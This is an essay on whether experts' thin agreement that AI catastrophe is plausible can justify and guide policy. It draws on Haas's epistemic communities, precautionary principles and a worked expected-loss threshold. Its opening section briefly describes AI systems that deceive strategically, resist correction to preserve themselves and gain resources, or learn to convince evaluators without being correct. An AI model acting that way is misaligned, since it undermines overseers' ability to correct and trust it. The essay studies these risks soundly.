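# Whether Agreement That AI Catastrophe Is Plausible Is Enough for Experts to Guide Policy

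## What the thin consensus is and what it might be enough for

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence open letter, on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by that day, Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most powerful AI systems, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, for their early research on neural networks. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the prize with them, had not signed.

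The letter publicly expressed a worry many AI researchers share, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably do what people intend. But they disagree about how the catastrophe would happen and what governments should do to prevent it. Whether such limited agreement can guide policy is a question about expert authority as much as about AI, and political scientists were studying versions of it long before 2023.

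### What the signatories put their names to

The signatories committed themselves to little more than the view that extinction from AI belongs among the problems governments treat as most pressing. Their statement leaves open how AI would cause extinction, how likely that is, when it might happen and what anyone should do about it. Even the comparison with nuclear war doesn't imply a particular probability, since a person could rank the two together because they think AI catastrophe is fairly likely, or because they think it is unlikely but would be worse than nuclear war.

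Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, left these things out on purpose. He told Roose that the brevity was meant to unite experts who might disagree about the nature of specific risks or how to prevent them, and that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. *Experts*, an Associated Press report from the same day (O'Brien 2023), quotes David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who had helped push for the letter, as saying he was not "wedded to some particular kind of risk". According to its preamble, the Center also wanted to create common knowledge, so that each worried expert would learn how many others were worried and know that the others had learned it too.

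A letter from two months earlier suggests that the statement's brevity may have helped it win signatures from leaders of AI companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, asked for a six-month pause in the development of the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, but leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not, and they rejected the call for a pause. In May the head of OpenAI signed the shorter statement, as did Microsoft's chief technology and science officers and the head of Google DeepMind. But the leaders may have objected to the effect of a pause on their own companies more than to the detail of the letter, so the comparison does not establish that experts agree only until somebody names a measure. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also records that Meta's leaders had not signed even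 the shorter text.

### Two premises

The agreement at issue is somewhat wider than the letter. Its two premises are that AI catastrophe has a non-negligible probability and that no reliable method of alignment exists. This consensus is thin because people can accept both premises and still disagree about how the harm would happen and what to do about it. A thick consensus would also cover the causes of the harm and how particular measures would reduce it.

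Catastrophe, in this debate, means harm to whole societies on the scale of a severe pandemic or a nuclear war, with human extinction as the extreme case. A probability is non-negligible if a responsible decision-maker could not treat it as zero. This threshold is low, and estimates above it vary widely. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. He told United States senators in a written statement that extinction is the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred agrees with him that the probability is non-negligible.

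"Plausible", the word often used for this premise, can also describe the state of the evidence for a danger, which is easily confused with the danger's probability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. It grades the direction and quality of the evidence for each property, and stresses that these grades are not probabilities. It rates six properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, as "weakly plausible", meaning that experiments point toward the danger but have serious flaws. The main flaw is that researchers ran the experiments in artificial settings that may not resemble real use. The review rates the evidence on autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself to new machines, as merely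 speculative, and finds that the evidence on situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, tilts against it. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which were a generation behind the frontier by the time the review appeared. Its findings affect how confident anyone can be in an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a system on examples and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour by hand, and it may learn something other than what they intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the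 old place. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The report concludes that alignment "remains an open scientific problem", although it describes several lines of research as promising.

More than 100 experts contributed to the document behind that conclusion, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. But the 2023 letter is a separate document that does not mention alignment, so its signatories may not all accept both premises.

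The two premises are also logically independent. A lack of alignment does not by itself make catastrophe likely because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, other safety measures might keep a misaligned system under control. A perfect alignment method would not remove the danger either, because a system that reliably does what its user wants would also help a user who wants to do harm.

### Three ways it could happen

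A threat model is a specific account of how AI would lead to catastrophe. Three of them recur in the debate.

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with what Bengio and colleagues call "no clear path to regaining control". Uuk and colleagues study the version in which a system resists correction because staying in operation and gathering resources would help it achieve almost any goal.

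In misuse, the system does what its user asks, and the user intends to cause harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

In a race between states, each government deploys its most powerful AI early because it expects a lasting advantage from being ahead, and each cuts back the safeguards that would slow it down. None feels able to slow down alone, and their haste leads to catastrophe through an accident, an attack or a war.

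These accounts are compatible, and a race could well make the other two more likely. The differences between them matter for policy because a measure that addresses one may do nothing about another. For example, checking the identity of everyone who buys access to a model can help prevent misuse, but it doesn't help if the developer cannot control the model.

The disagreement continues within each threat model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two prominent definitions of loss of control. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for makers of general-purpose AI, control is lost when humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition that Bengio and his co-authors use also requires that there be no clear way to regain control. If operators lost the ability to shut down a model for one afternoon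 and then regained it, that would meet only the European definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that much of the existing work never defines control, and adds that humans could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Two experts who both fear "loss of control" may therefore have different events in mind, and would presumably want governments to watch for different signs.

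### What an epistemic community shares

The best-known account of how experts guide governments asks for more agreement than this. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

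1. values, which give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs, drawn from their analysis of what produces the problem;
3. notions of validity, that is, standards for judging what counts as knowledge in their field;
4. a policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they direct at the problem in the conviction that people will be better off for it.

In this scheme, causal beliefs let experts trace what Haas calls "the multiple linkages between possible policy actions and desired outcomes". The ozone layer, one of the cases in his special issue, is a simple example. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, and less ozone lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Anyone who accepts this chain can infer a policy from it,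 because if factories stop making the gases, less chlorine reaches the ozone and fewer people fall ill. If chemists had agreed only that the ozone layer was in danger, their agreement would have given a government that believed them no basis for choosing among banning spray cans, grounding high-flying aircraft and waiting.

Causal beliefs also separate an epistemic community from an interest group. Haas argued that if new findings undermined those beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. This distinction is relevant to the 2023 letter because several of its most prominent signatories run companies that sell AI. O'Brien reported that some critics complained that such warnings advertise the products' power and distract from harms they already cause.

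People who hold the thin consensus meet Haas's criteria only in part. They share at least the value that humanity should survive. Their standards of validity are less settled, since some rely on experiments and others on theoretical arguments about how goal-directed systems behave. Uuk and colleagues say their review does not disconfirm those arguments. By definition, people who hold the thin consensus lack shared causal beliefs. The nearest thing they have to a common policy enterprise may be a research agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and reports a high level of agreement on what to study. It also states that it is a scientific consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document".

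Some writers have nonetheless found an epistemic community in AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) credits AI researchers and engineers with a strong set of shared causal beliefs and common policy projects, but acknowledges doubts about whether those concerned with military AI are coherent enough to have much effect. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who in 2024 applied the term to a close-knit AI safety community with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They thought this community had outsized influence on policy and was at risk of uniform thinking. These claims need not conflict with a thin consensus. A small circle may well share an account of causes that the much larger and more varied group behind the 2023 letter does not, and the letter reached that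 larger group by leaving the account out.

### Enough for what

Thin consensus might be enough for any of three things, which writers on AI policy often run together.

The agreement is enough for warrant if it gives experts good grounds to advise governments to act, and governments good grounds to listen. It is enough for selection if it picks out one course of action over the alternatives, and enough for influence if it leads governments to do something they would not otherwise have done.

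An argument can warrant attention to a problem without helping anyone select a policy. Suppose a legislator accepts both premises of the thin consensus and reasonably concludes that AI deserves her attention. She then hears three proposals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supports government licences for makers of the largest models and an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy. Bourgon wants global checks that would stop anyone from developing smarter-than-human AI until there is a broad scientific consensus that it is safe to proceed. The March 2023 letter calls for a six-month pause. All three proposals address the same worry, and the two premises give her no grounds for choosing among them.

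Experts can also know fairly well which measures to select, yet lack the influence to get them adopted. Casper and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they attribute the failure to developers' weak incentives and weak accountability. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, they judge that the science is comparatively mature and that the obstacle is getting methods standardised and adopted.

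Influence can come without either of the others. Haas said explicitly that he was studying the political influence of expert communities, not the correctness of their advice, and that such communities "do not necessarily generate truth". He also noted that officials sometimes consult experts to legitimize a policy they already want, or to excuse a decision to wait. A warning that recommends no specific measure seems especially open to this use, because a government can cite it to support almost any decision.

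Evidence on one question therefore settles little about the others. A long record of governments ignoring expert warnings would be evidence that experts have little influence, but it wouldn't affect whether their agreement warrants action. Similarly, a sound argument for precaution doesn't show what a cabinet will do.

People take four positions on the thin consensus, partly because they are asking different questions. Two groups disagree about whether it justifies action. Defenders of precaution hold that a plausible catastrophe justifies protective action even if experts cannot explain how it would happen, while sceptics reply that expert worry, however widespread, is too weak a basis for policy. Those who reason from Haas ask when experts steer governments, and hold that they do so only when they agree on what causes the harm and how a measure would prevent it. Others hold that thin agreement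 supports some measures but not others. This is close to what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy.

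## The case that plausible catastrophe is enough to justify precaution

Defenders of precaution deny that governments should wait until experts agree on how AI would cause a catastrophe. Their argument has four steps:

1. There is a realistic chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and nobody could undo it.
2. No reliable method of alignment exists, yet developers keep building more powerful systems.
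3. When a possible harm is this grave, uncertainty about its likelihood or its causes is no reason to delay protection.
4. Some protective measures cost little compared with the harm they could prevent.

They conclude that governments should adopt such measures now. The first two steps add little to the thin consensus. The third is a rule for acting under uncertainty, and most of the philosophical dispute is about it. The fourth is a factual claim about what particular measures do, and someone can accept the other three and still reject it.

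In September 2026 two senior researchers at AI companies stated the first steps of the argument for precaution in strong terms. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Two days earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines smarter than people, and he wondered how to alert others. A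 commentary on the web forum LessWrong, also titled *An Alien Mind*, summarises his remedies as voluntary slowdowns, coordination over the pace of development and more alignment research, some of it done by AI systems.

Some researchers would dispute the second step. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some of them now think the field is most of the way to solving alignment, a view its author rejects. But the precautionary argument can hold even for people who are quite optimistic about alignment, as long as a realistic chance of failure remains.

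### What precautionary principles require

The third step is a version of the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of the principle's appeal to regulators' past mistakes. Regulators ignored the possibility that asbestos caused lung disease because nobody had proved it. By the time researchers established the connection, it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

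Governments adopted a well-known version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. They declared that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This demand is weak because, as Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, someone who takes no precautions at all complies with it as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their excuse.

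At the Wingspread Conference in 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists held that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. This principle allows for some ignorance about causes, so it seems to suit experts who agree only that AI catastrophe is plausible. But the words "some" and "fully" imply that much about the causes is already known. With asbestos, the open question was whether one known material caused certain diseases, whereas experts who fear AI disagree about which process is dangerous.

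Strong versions of the principle also face a logical difficulty. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) considered versions that require regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He argued that these versions forbid every option open to a government, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. Later proposals limit the cases to which the principle applies, to avoid this problem.

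In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a core precautionary principle based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurdly cautious if applied everywhere. Suppose one option yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore restricted the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he drew from the political philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The options they reject must have possible outcomes that are unacceptable, and those outcomes must be realistic.

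Three of the conditions fit AI fairly well. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are unreliable, extinction is unacceptable on almost any view, and the agreement of many specialists is some evidence that the threat is realistic. The condition that people care little about the potential gains from superintelligence is harder to meet. It may hold for people who are content with the world as it is, but someone with an incurable disease may care about little besides the hope that AI will find a treatment. Gardiner thought that people who argue over climate policy mostly dispute whether his conditions hold, and the same is probably true of AI.

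Gardiner supported his maximin principle partly by its fit with cases where caution seems obviously right, such as buying insurance. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a direct reply to him, objects that a handful of practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank such practices on a single scale from weak to strong. If this is correct, maximin's fit with insurance is poor evidence for it, though it may still be the right rule for AI.

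Sunstein rejected the strong precautionary principle but defended two narrower ones. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argued for precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. First, people sometimes underestimate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Second, politicians delay precautions that have immediate costs and distant benefits. Third, risk, where decision-makers know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they do not. Only the third reason depends on ignorance of the probabilities, since a government could make the first two errors even if it knew them exactly.

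Sunstein's companion principle concerns irreversible harm. When regulators don't know how large or how likely such a harm is, Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that they pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The reasoning comes from economics. For example, a country that postpones clearing a rainforest can learn more about the forest's value before making a decision it can't reverse, and that ability to choose later is worth paying for. A government that prepared the legal and technical means to halt the training of a dangerous model, without yet using them, would be buying such an option.

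Philosophers also disagree about why the worst case deserves extra weight. One explanation is ambiguity-aversion, a dislike of gambles whose probabilities are unknown. Another is risk-avoidance, which gives bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends risk-avoidance as the better basis for the precautionary principle. On that view, the case for precaution would still hold if experts agreed on a firm probability of AI catastrophe, because a known 5% chance can still deserve more weight than its expected loss suggests.

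Gardiner and Sunstein offer little help in choosing between precautions. Daniel Steel addresses that choice more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, though he admits that the principle is notoriously hard to define. His version starts from the requirement that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. To apply it, a decision-maker must specify three things, which Steel calls a tripod: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what precaution to take. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions postponing a technology, banning it and studying it further as examples of precautions.

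Steel then requires proportionality between the three parts, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency rules out a precaution if the standard of harm and evidence used to recommend it also counts against it. Efficiency requires the decision-maker to choose the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. People who hold the thin consensus can supply two of the three parts. They agree on a harm that is bad enough, and they can argue that expert agreement meets a modest standard of evidence, but they have not agreed on a precaution, which is the third part.

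### When a measure is worth its cost

Simple arithmetic shows how much experts need to know before they can recommend a particular measure. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if governments do nothing, and let L be the loss the catastrophe would cause. A measure costs C and removes a fraction e of the risk, so the probability falls from p to p(1 − e). Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, society pays C and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. The measure is worthwhile when

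C + p(1 − e)L < pL.

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < epL. If e is above zero, dividing by eL gives the threshold that p must exceed:

p > C/(eL).

Suppose L is 1,000, C is 2 and e is 0.1, so that the catastrophe is 500 times as bad as the cost of the measure and the measure removes a tenth of the risk. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The threshold is then 2/(0.1 × 1,000), or 2%. Three experts who put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, 10% and 40% disagree widely about the danger, but they should all back the measure because their estimates all exceed 2%.

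If the same measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises to 20%, and two of the three experts should oppose it. The table shows the expected loss that the measure would avert, which has to exceed its cost of 2, and adds a fourth expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Loss averted if e = 0.1 | Loss averted if e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
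| 1% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 40% | 40 | 4 |

The expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% accepts that it is non-negligible but should still reject the measure, even at the higher level of effectiveness. So an expert can accept the first premise of the thin consensus and still consistently reject some moderately priced precautions.

A measure can also make catastrophe more likely, in which case e is negative. Such a measure adds to the expected loss on top of its own cost, so no probability of catastrophe, however high, can justify it.

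Disagreement about p may therefore not matter, as long as all the estimates lie on the same side of the threshold. This also weakens the objection that nobody can calculate the probability of an unprecedented event. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson warned against the "tuxedo fallacy" of treating every uncertain decision as if its odds were known, like those of a casino bet. But an expert who judges that p is comfortably above 2% does not need a more exact estimate. How far to trust even that rough judgement is a separate question.

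Ignorance of e is a bigger problem, though experts don't need to know its exact value either. If they think a measure is equally likely to remove a tenth of the risk or to do nothing, they can use the average, 0.05, and the threshold becomes 4%. All three of the original experts would still support the measure. If they think it is equally likely to remove a tenth of the risk or to add a tenth, the average is zero and none of them should support it. Not knowing whether a measure helps or harms is therefore the most damaging kind of ignorance, and experts without causal beliefs have little to go on in settling that. Turner and Hartzell make the same point when they ask how anyone could identify the most effective precaution "without having some understanding of the relevant causal relations".

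Minimax regret appears to get around this problem. Under this decision rule, people choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. With the same illustrative numbers, a government that adopts a useless measure regrets having spent 2. A government that rejects a measure that would have prevented the catastrophe regrets a loss of 998, which is the 1,000 it suffers minus the 2 it saved. Minimax regret therefore favours the measure without using any probabilities. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke used similar reasoning in 1993 to defend precautions whose effectiveness is uncertain, as long as the expected damage from doing nothing is large enough. They also favoured measures that bring other benefits if they fail in their main purpose, which in effect lowers C.

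The result assumes that the measure is useless at worst. If it could instead cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, a government that adopted it could regret a loss of 1,002, and minimax regret would narrowly favour doing nothing.

### Who has to prove what

Experts could avoid estimating the effects of many measures if the law presumed that a dangerous technology was prohibited. The Wingspread group took this approach by placing the burden of proof on those who want to carry out an activity, and a public statement from October 2025 applies the same idea to AI.

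On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter of March 2023, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the signatories want a global ban, not the temporary pause that the 2023 letter called for.

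The press release lists several quite different worries, including economic displacement, lost civil liberties, threats to national security and human extinction. Signatories need not share all of them, as with the one-sentence letter of 2023, but unlike that letter, the statement proposes a specific measure.

The statement handles expert disagreement differently from ordinary regulation. Ordinarily, a developer may go ahead unless somebody shows that the activity is harmful, so disagreement among experts about how it would do harm weakens the case for stopping it. The statement instead keeps the ban on superintelligence in place until experts agree that it will be safe. One expert may fear loss of control and another a race between states, but neither believes that superintelligence will be safe, so their thin consensus is enough to keep the ban.

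Critics of reversing the burden of proof often object that no one can prove a technology safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misunderstanding, since the usual demand is for evidence of safety up to some threshold, not certainty. The statement's threshold is broad consensus, which requires neither proof nor unanimity, but the wording leaves open who would judge whether a consensus exists and how many dissenters would be too many. Lifting the ban would also require public consent, so experts could keep it in place but could not end it alone.

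Reversing the burden of proof may also improve the evidence. Alessandra Arcuri, a legal scholar, observed in 2007 that developers have a reason to investigate safety if they must demonstrate it, and a reason not to if they may proceed until somebody proves harm. She suggested sharing the burden, with those who want restrictions offering some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and developers supplying information about what they are doing. This seems a more natural use of the thin consensus than an outright ban. Agreement among many specialists could count as the initial evidence, and developers would then have to produce their own.

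None of this shows that a ban would work. Shifting the burden of proof changes who has to produce evidence, but the ban's benefit still depends on whether developers everywhere obey it. If only the most careful developers obeyed, the ban could leave less careful ones in the lead.

### When precaution might itself be catastrophic

The philosopher Neil Manson made this kind of worry into a general objection in 2002. According to Turner and Hartzell, he was objecting to what he called the "catastrophe principle", which requires precaution whenever a catastrophic effect is merely possible, meaning that nothing people know rules it out. Manson compared it to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because disbelief might lead to eternal suffering. A familiar reply to the wager is that some other god might punish exactly those who believe in order to protect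 themselves. Any precaution might likewise lead to catastrophe, so the catastrophe principle gives as much reason to reject the precaution as to take it.

Two versions of the objection apply to AI. One is that slower development leads to deaths because medicines and other inventions arrive later, or too late to stop some other disaster. The other is that a country that restrains its own developers lets a rival state get ahead. Scott Bessent, the United States Treasury Secretary, made the second argument in September 2026, when he said that America could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". His argument has the same form as the one he was resisting, because he treated the possibility of an outcome he regarded as catastrophic as enough to settle the question.

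Defenders of precaution reply first that a threat must be plausible before it counts. Gardiner's condition that outcomes be realistic serves this purpose. The philosopher David Resnik limited his proposed principle to plausible threats, and he held that plausibility requires scientific arguments, such as those based on precedent, analogy or a hypothesis's fit with existing knowledge. Such a condition excludes vengeful gods and disasters invented to win an argument. Manson's objection therefore fails as a general refutation of precaution, because the catastrophe principle he attacked has no such condition.

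It does not answer the two objections about AI. If loss of control is a realistic prospect, so is a rival state gaining a military advantage from AI. Many people who fear AI catastrophe accept this, since a race between states is one of the ways they think catastrophe could happen. Lost medical benefits are realistic too, although defenders of precaution can reasonably reply that catastrophe would be a larger harm. The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon compared the worst outcomes of acting and not acting on climate change. At worst, precaution would waste money that people could have spent better, while inaction could make survival on Earth very difficult or impossible. Delayed benefits from AI are worse than wasted money, because people may die waiting for them, but humanity can recover from a delay, unlike extinction.

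Steel's requirement of consistency is a better reply to the objection about rival states. If experts set the standard of evidence low enough to count a disputed path to extinction, they must also count a credible path from one country's restraint to another's dominance. A ban in one country alone then fails the test, because the evidence against it meets the same standard as the evidence for it. Defenders can still choose a precaution that avoids this problem, such as an agreement that also binds rivals, or a less burdensome domestic measure that does not slow anyone down. Those who want a global ban are in effect choosing the first option, but they must then show that rivals would comply.

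Disagreement about p begins to matter again once precaution carries serious risks of its own, as the threshold formula also shows. Suppose a measure with the earlier illustrative values (C = 2, e = 0.1 and L = 1,000) also adds half a percentage point to the probability of a second, equally bad catastrophe. This side effect adds 5 in expected loss to the measure's cost, which raises the total to 7 and the threshold from 2% to 7%. The expert at 5% should now oppose the measure, while the experts at 10% and 40% should still support it. If the side effect is a full percentage point, the threshold is 12% and only the expert at 40% should support the measure.

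Defenders of precaution also use history to answer Sunstein's charge of paralysis. They argue that the charge assumes the dangers of acting and of not acting are roughly balanced, which is seldom true in practice. Steel examined cases that others had cited as excessive precaution and found that in many of them regulators had imposed no restriction at all. Where they had, the effects were mostly small and easy to reverse, as with a warning label on products containing saccharin in the United States. Delays in responding to real threats, by contrast, had often led to serious and lasting harm. This is a fair argument for modest restrictions on AI, which are about as easy to withdraw as a label. It offers much less support for a worldwide ban on a technology that governments believe will decide their military standing, because the saccharin dispute involved no comparable stakes.

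### Tiny probabilities

Another objection is that, even if precautions are safe, there may be nothing to limit them. In the formula, the threshold falls as the loss, L, rises. If L is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000 and the other illustrative values stay the same, the threshold drops from 2% to 0.002%, or one chance in 50,000. Someone who values all future generations could set L even higher. Whoever could describe the worst disaster would then control policy, however unlikely that disaster was.

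Some formulations of the precautionary principle, if followed strictly, could leave a government with no options. The philosopher Martin Peterson once set out a rule that rejects any option with a chance above zero of an outcome below a certain level, and almost every large decision carries some tiny chance of disaster.

Defenders answer that the case about AI does not depend on tiny probabilities, as *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hubinger's estimate is above one in ten, and people buy insurance and build flood defences against much less likely dangers. If estimates of this size are anywhere near right, the objection does not apply to the argument defenders make, and a government could take AI risk seriously while refusing to act on one-in-a-million chances.

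Requiring that a threat be plausible might also set a limit, but Resnik allowed that a scientifically plausible threat can still be almost impossible. The philosophers Anton Petrenko and Dan McArthur have argued that once a very grave harm is scientifically plausible, its probability becomes almost irrelevant, which brings back the original problem. According to Turner and Hartzell, a limit is hard to choose because a standard of evidence that is too low makes every activity a threat, while one that is too high excludes the uncertain cases the principle was devised for.

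The benefit of a measure depends on p multiplied by e, which can be very small even when p is high. Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and a proposal would remove one ten-thousandth of that risk. The chance that the proposal averts a catastrophe is then one in 100,000. With L at 1,000, its expected benefit is 0.01, far below a cost of 2. Someone who responded by raising L until the expected benefit exceeded the cost would be using the kind of reasoning that critics of Pascal's wager object to.

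## The case that experts need a shared account of causes

Experts can't judge how much a measure would reduce risk without some account of how the harm would happen. Political scientists who draw on Haas argue that experts influence governments mainly by explaining causes. They would therefore expect experts who agree only that AI catastrophe is plausible to have little influence as a group, however many there are.

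Even if they are right, a government that ignores the thin consensus may be making a mistake.

### From uncertainty to treaties

Haas doubted that governments know their own interests when problems are technical, although many theories of international relations assume they do. A government that doesn't understand a problem may not know what it wants, and experts can then help shape its aims as well as its methods. He described a process driven by uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalization, in which officials come to see their interests differently.

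The process begins when officials realise that they don't know enough to act. They are especially likely to look for advice when a policy's success depends on what other states do, or when they can estimate only some of an action's many consequences. Decisions about AI have both features. But officials often overlook the limits of their understanding, and Haas thought it often takes a crisis or shock to make them seek help. A shock also unsettles ordinary politics, because leaders can no longer tell who their allies will be or which policies will keep them in office. Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves, when a new finding reaches the news and alarms both officials and the public.

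Experts need few shared causal beliefs at this stage. A one-sentence warning from hundreds of researchers may be enough to convince a minister that she has a problem she doesn't understand. But experts who are invited to advise don't yet have influence. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) argues that uncertainty is the normal state of international politics, and that governments may call on experts more often after a crisis without being any more likely to follow their advice.

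Experts need beliefs about causes once officials ask them what to do. According to Haas, experts then describe what is likely to follow from each policy, or from doing nothing, and point out where solving one problem would make another worse. They also narrow the options by showing that some would not work. Haas quoted the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", and experts gain some of that power through their understanding of causes.

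Agreement that AI catastrophe is plausible would not help a legislator decide whether to vote for a law that makes developers keep their models' parameters secret. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. Among experts who share that view of catastrophe, those who mainly fear misuse should favour the law, because a criminal with a copy could strip out the safeguards. Those who fear that a developer will lose control of its own system may see less benefit, because the danger starts inside the company. Those who fear a race between states may worry that secrecy would make rivals more suspicious.

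Officials may then change their minds about what they have at stake. Experts can tell a government directly where its interests lie, or describe the problem in a way that lets officials work this out for themselves. When governments were considering a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, experts helped officials see who would gain and lose. A government that has revised its view of its interests may then persuade others, and their policies start to converge.

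A government's interests in AI depend heavily on where the danger comes from. If the main danger is a system that nobody can control, there is no advantage in building it first, and rival states share an interest in holding back. If the main danger is terrorists with access to a powerful model, a leading state may conclude that it should stay ahead and keep its best models to itself. The US Treasury Secretary's claim that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead seems to assume that whoever leads will be able to control what they build. Someone who accepts that catastrophe is plausible could still hold either view of the main danger.

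Finally, experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, and their assumptions become part of regulations and treaties. *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* (Adler and Haas, 1992) concludes that expert communities have lasting influence mainly through the institutions they help to create. Institutions seldom reconsider their early choices unless a crisis forces them to. Haas gives the example of Norway's oil ministry, which in the 1970s applied its existing safety regulations for oil tankers to offshore rigs.

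A new AI agency would also need a theory of what makes AI dangerous. An agency that licensed models by the computing power used to train them would be assuming that danger grows with computing power, while one that licensed particular uses would be assuming that danger depends more on what people do with a model. Agreement that AI catastrophe is plausible might persuade a government to set up an agency, but the agency's staff would have to choose the theory, and their choice could last for decades.

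Agreement about causes doesn't always lead to action. Haas mentions that international efforts to coordinate commodity policy collapsed when new research led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains. AI researchers who agreed on a threat model might likewise find that a measure they had favoured was useless.

### How well the evidence supports the requirement

The evidence for this process consists mostly of case studies, which are stronger evidence that expert communities matter than that they need to agree on causes. Haas recommended comparing countries and organisations where a community was active with others where it was not. Such a comparison can show that the community made a difference, but it can't easily isolate the effect of shared causal beliefs, because the members also shared values, standards of evidence and a policy project.

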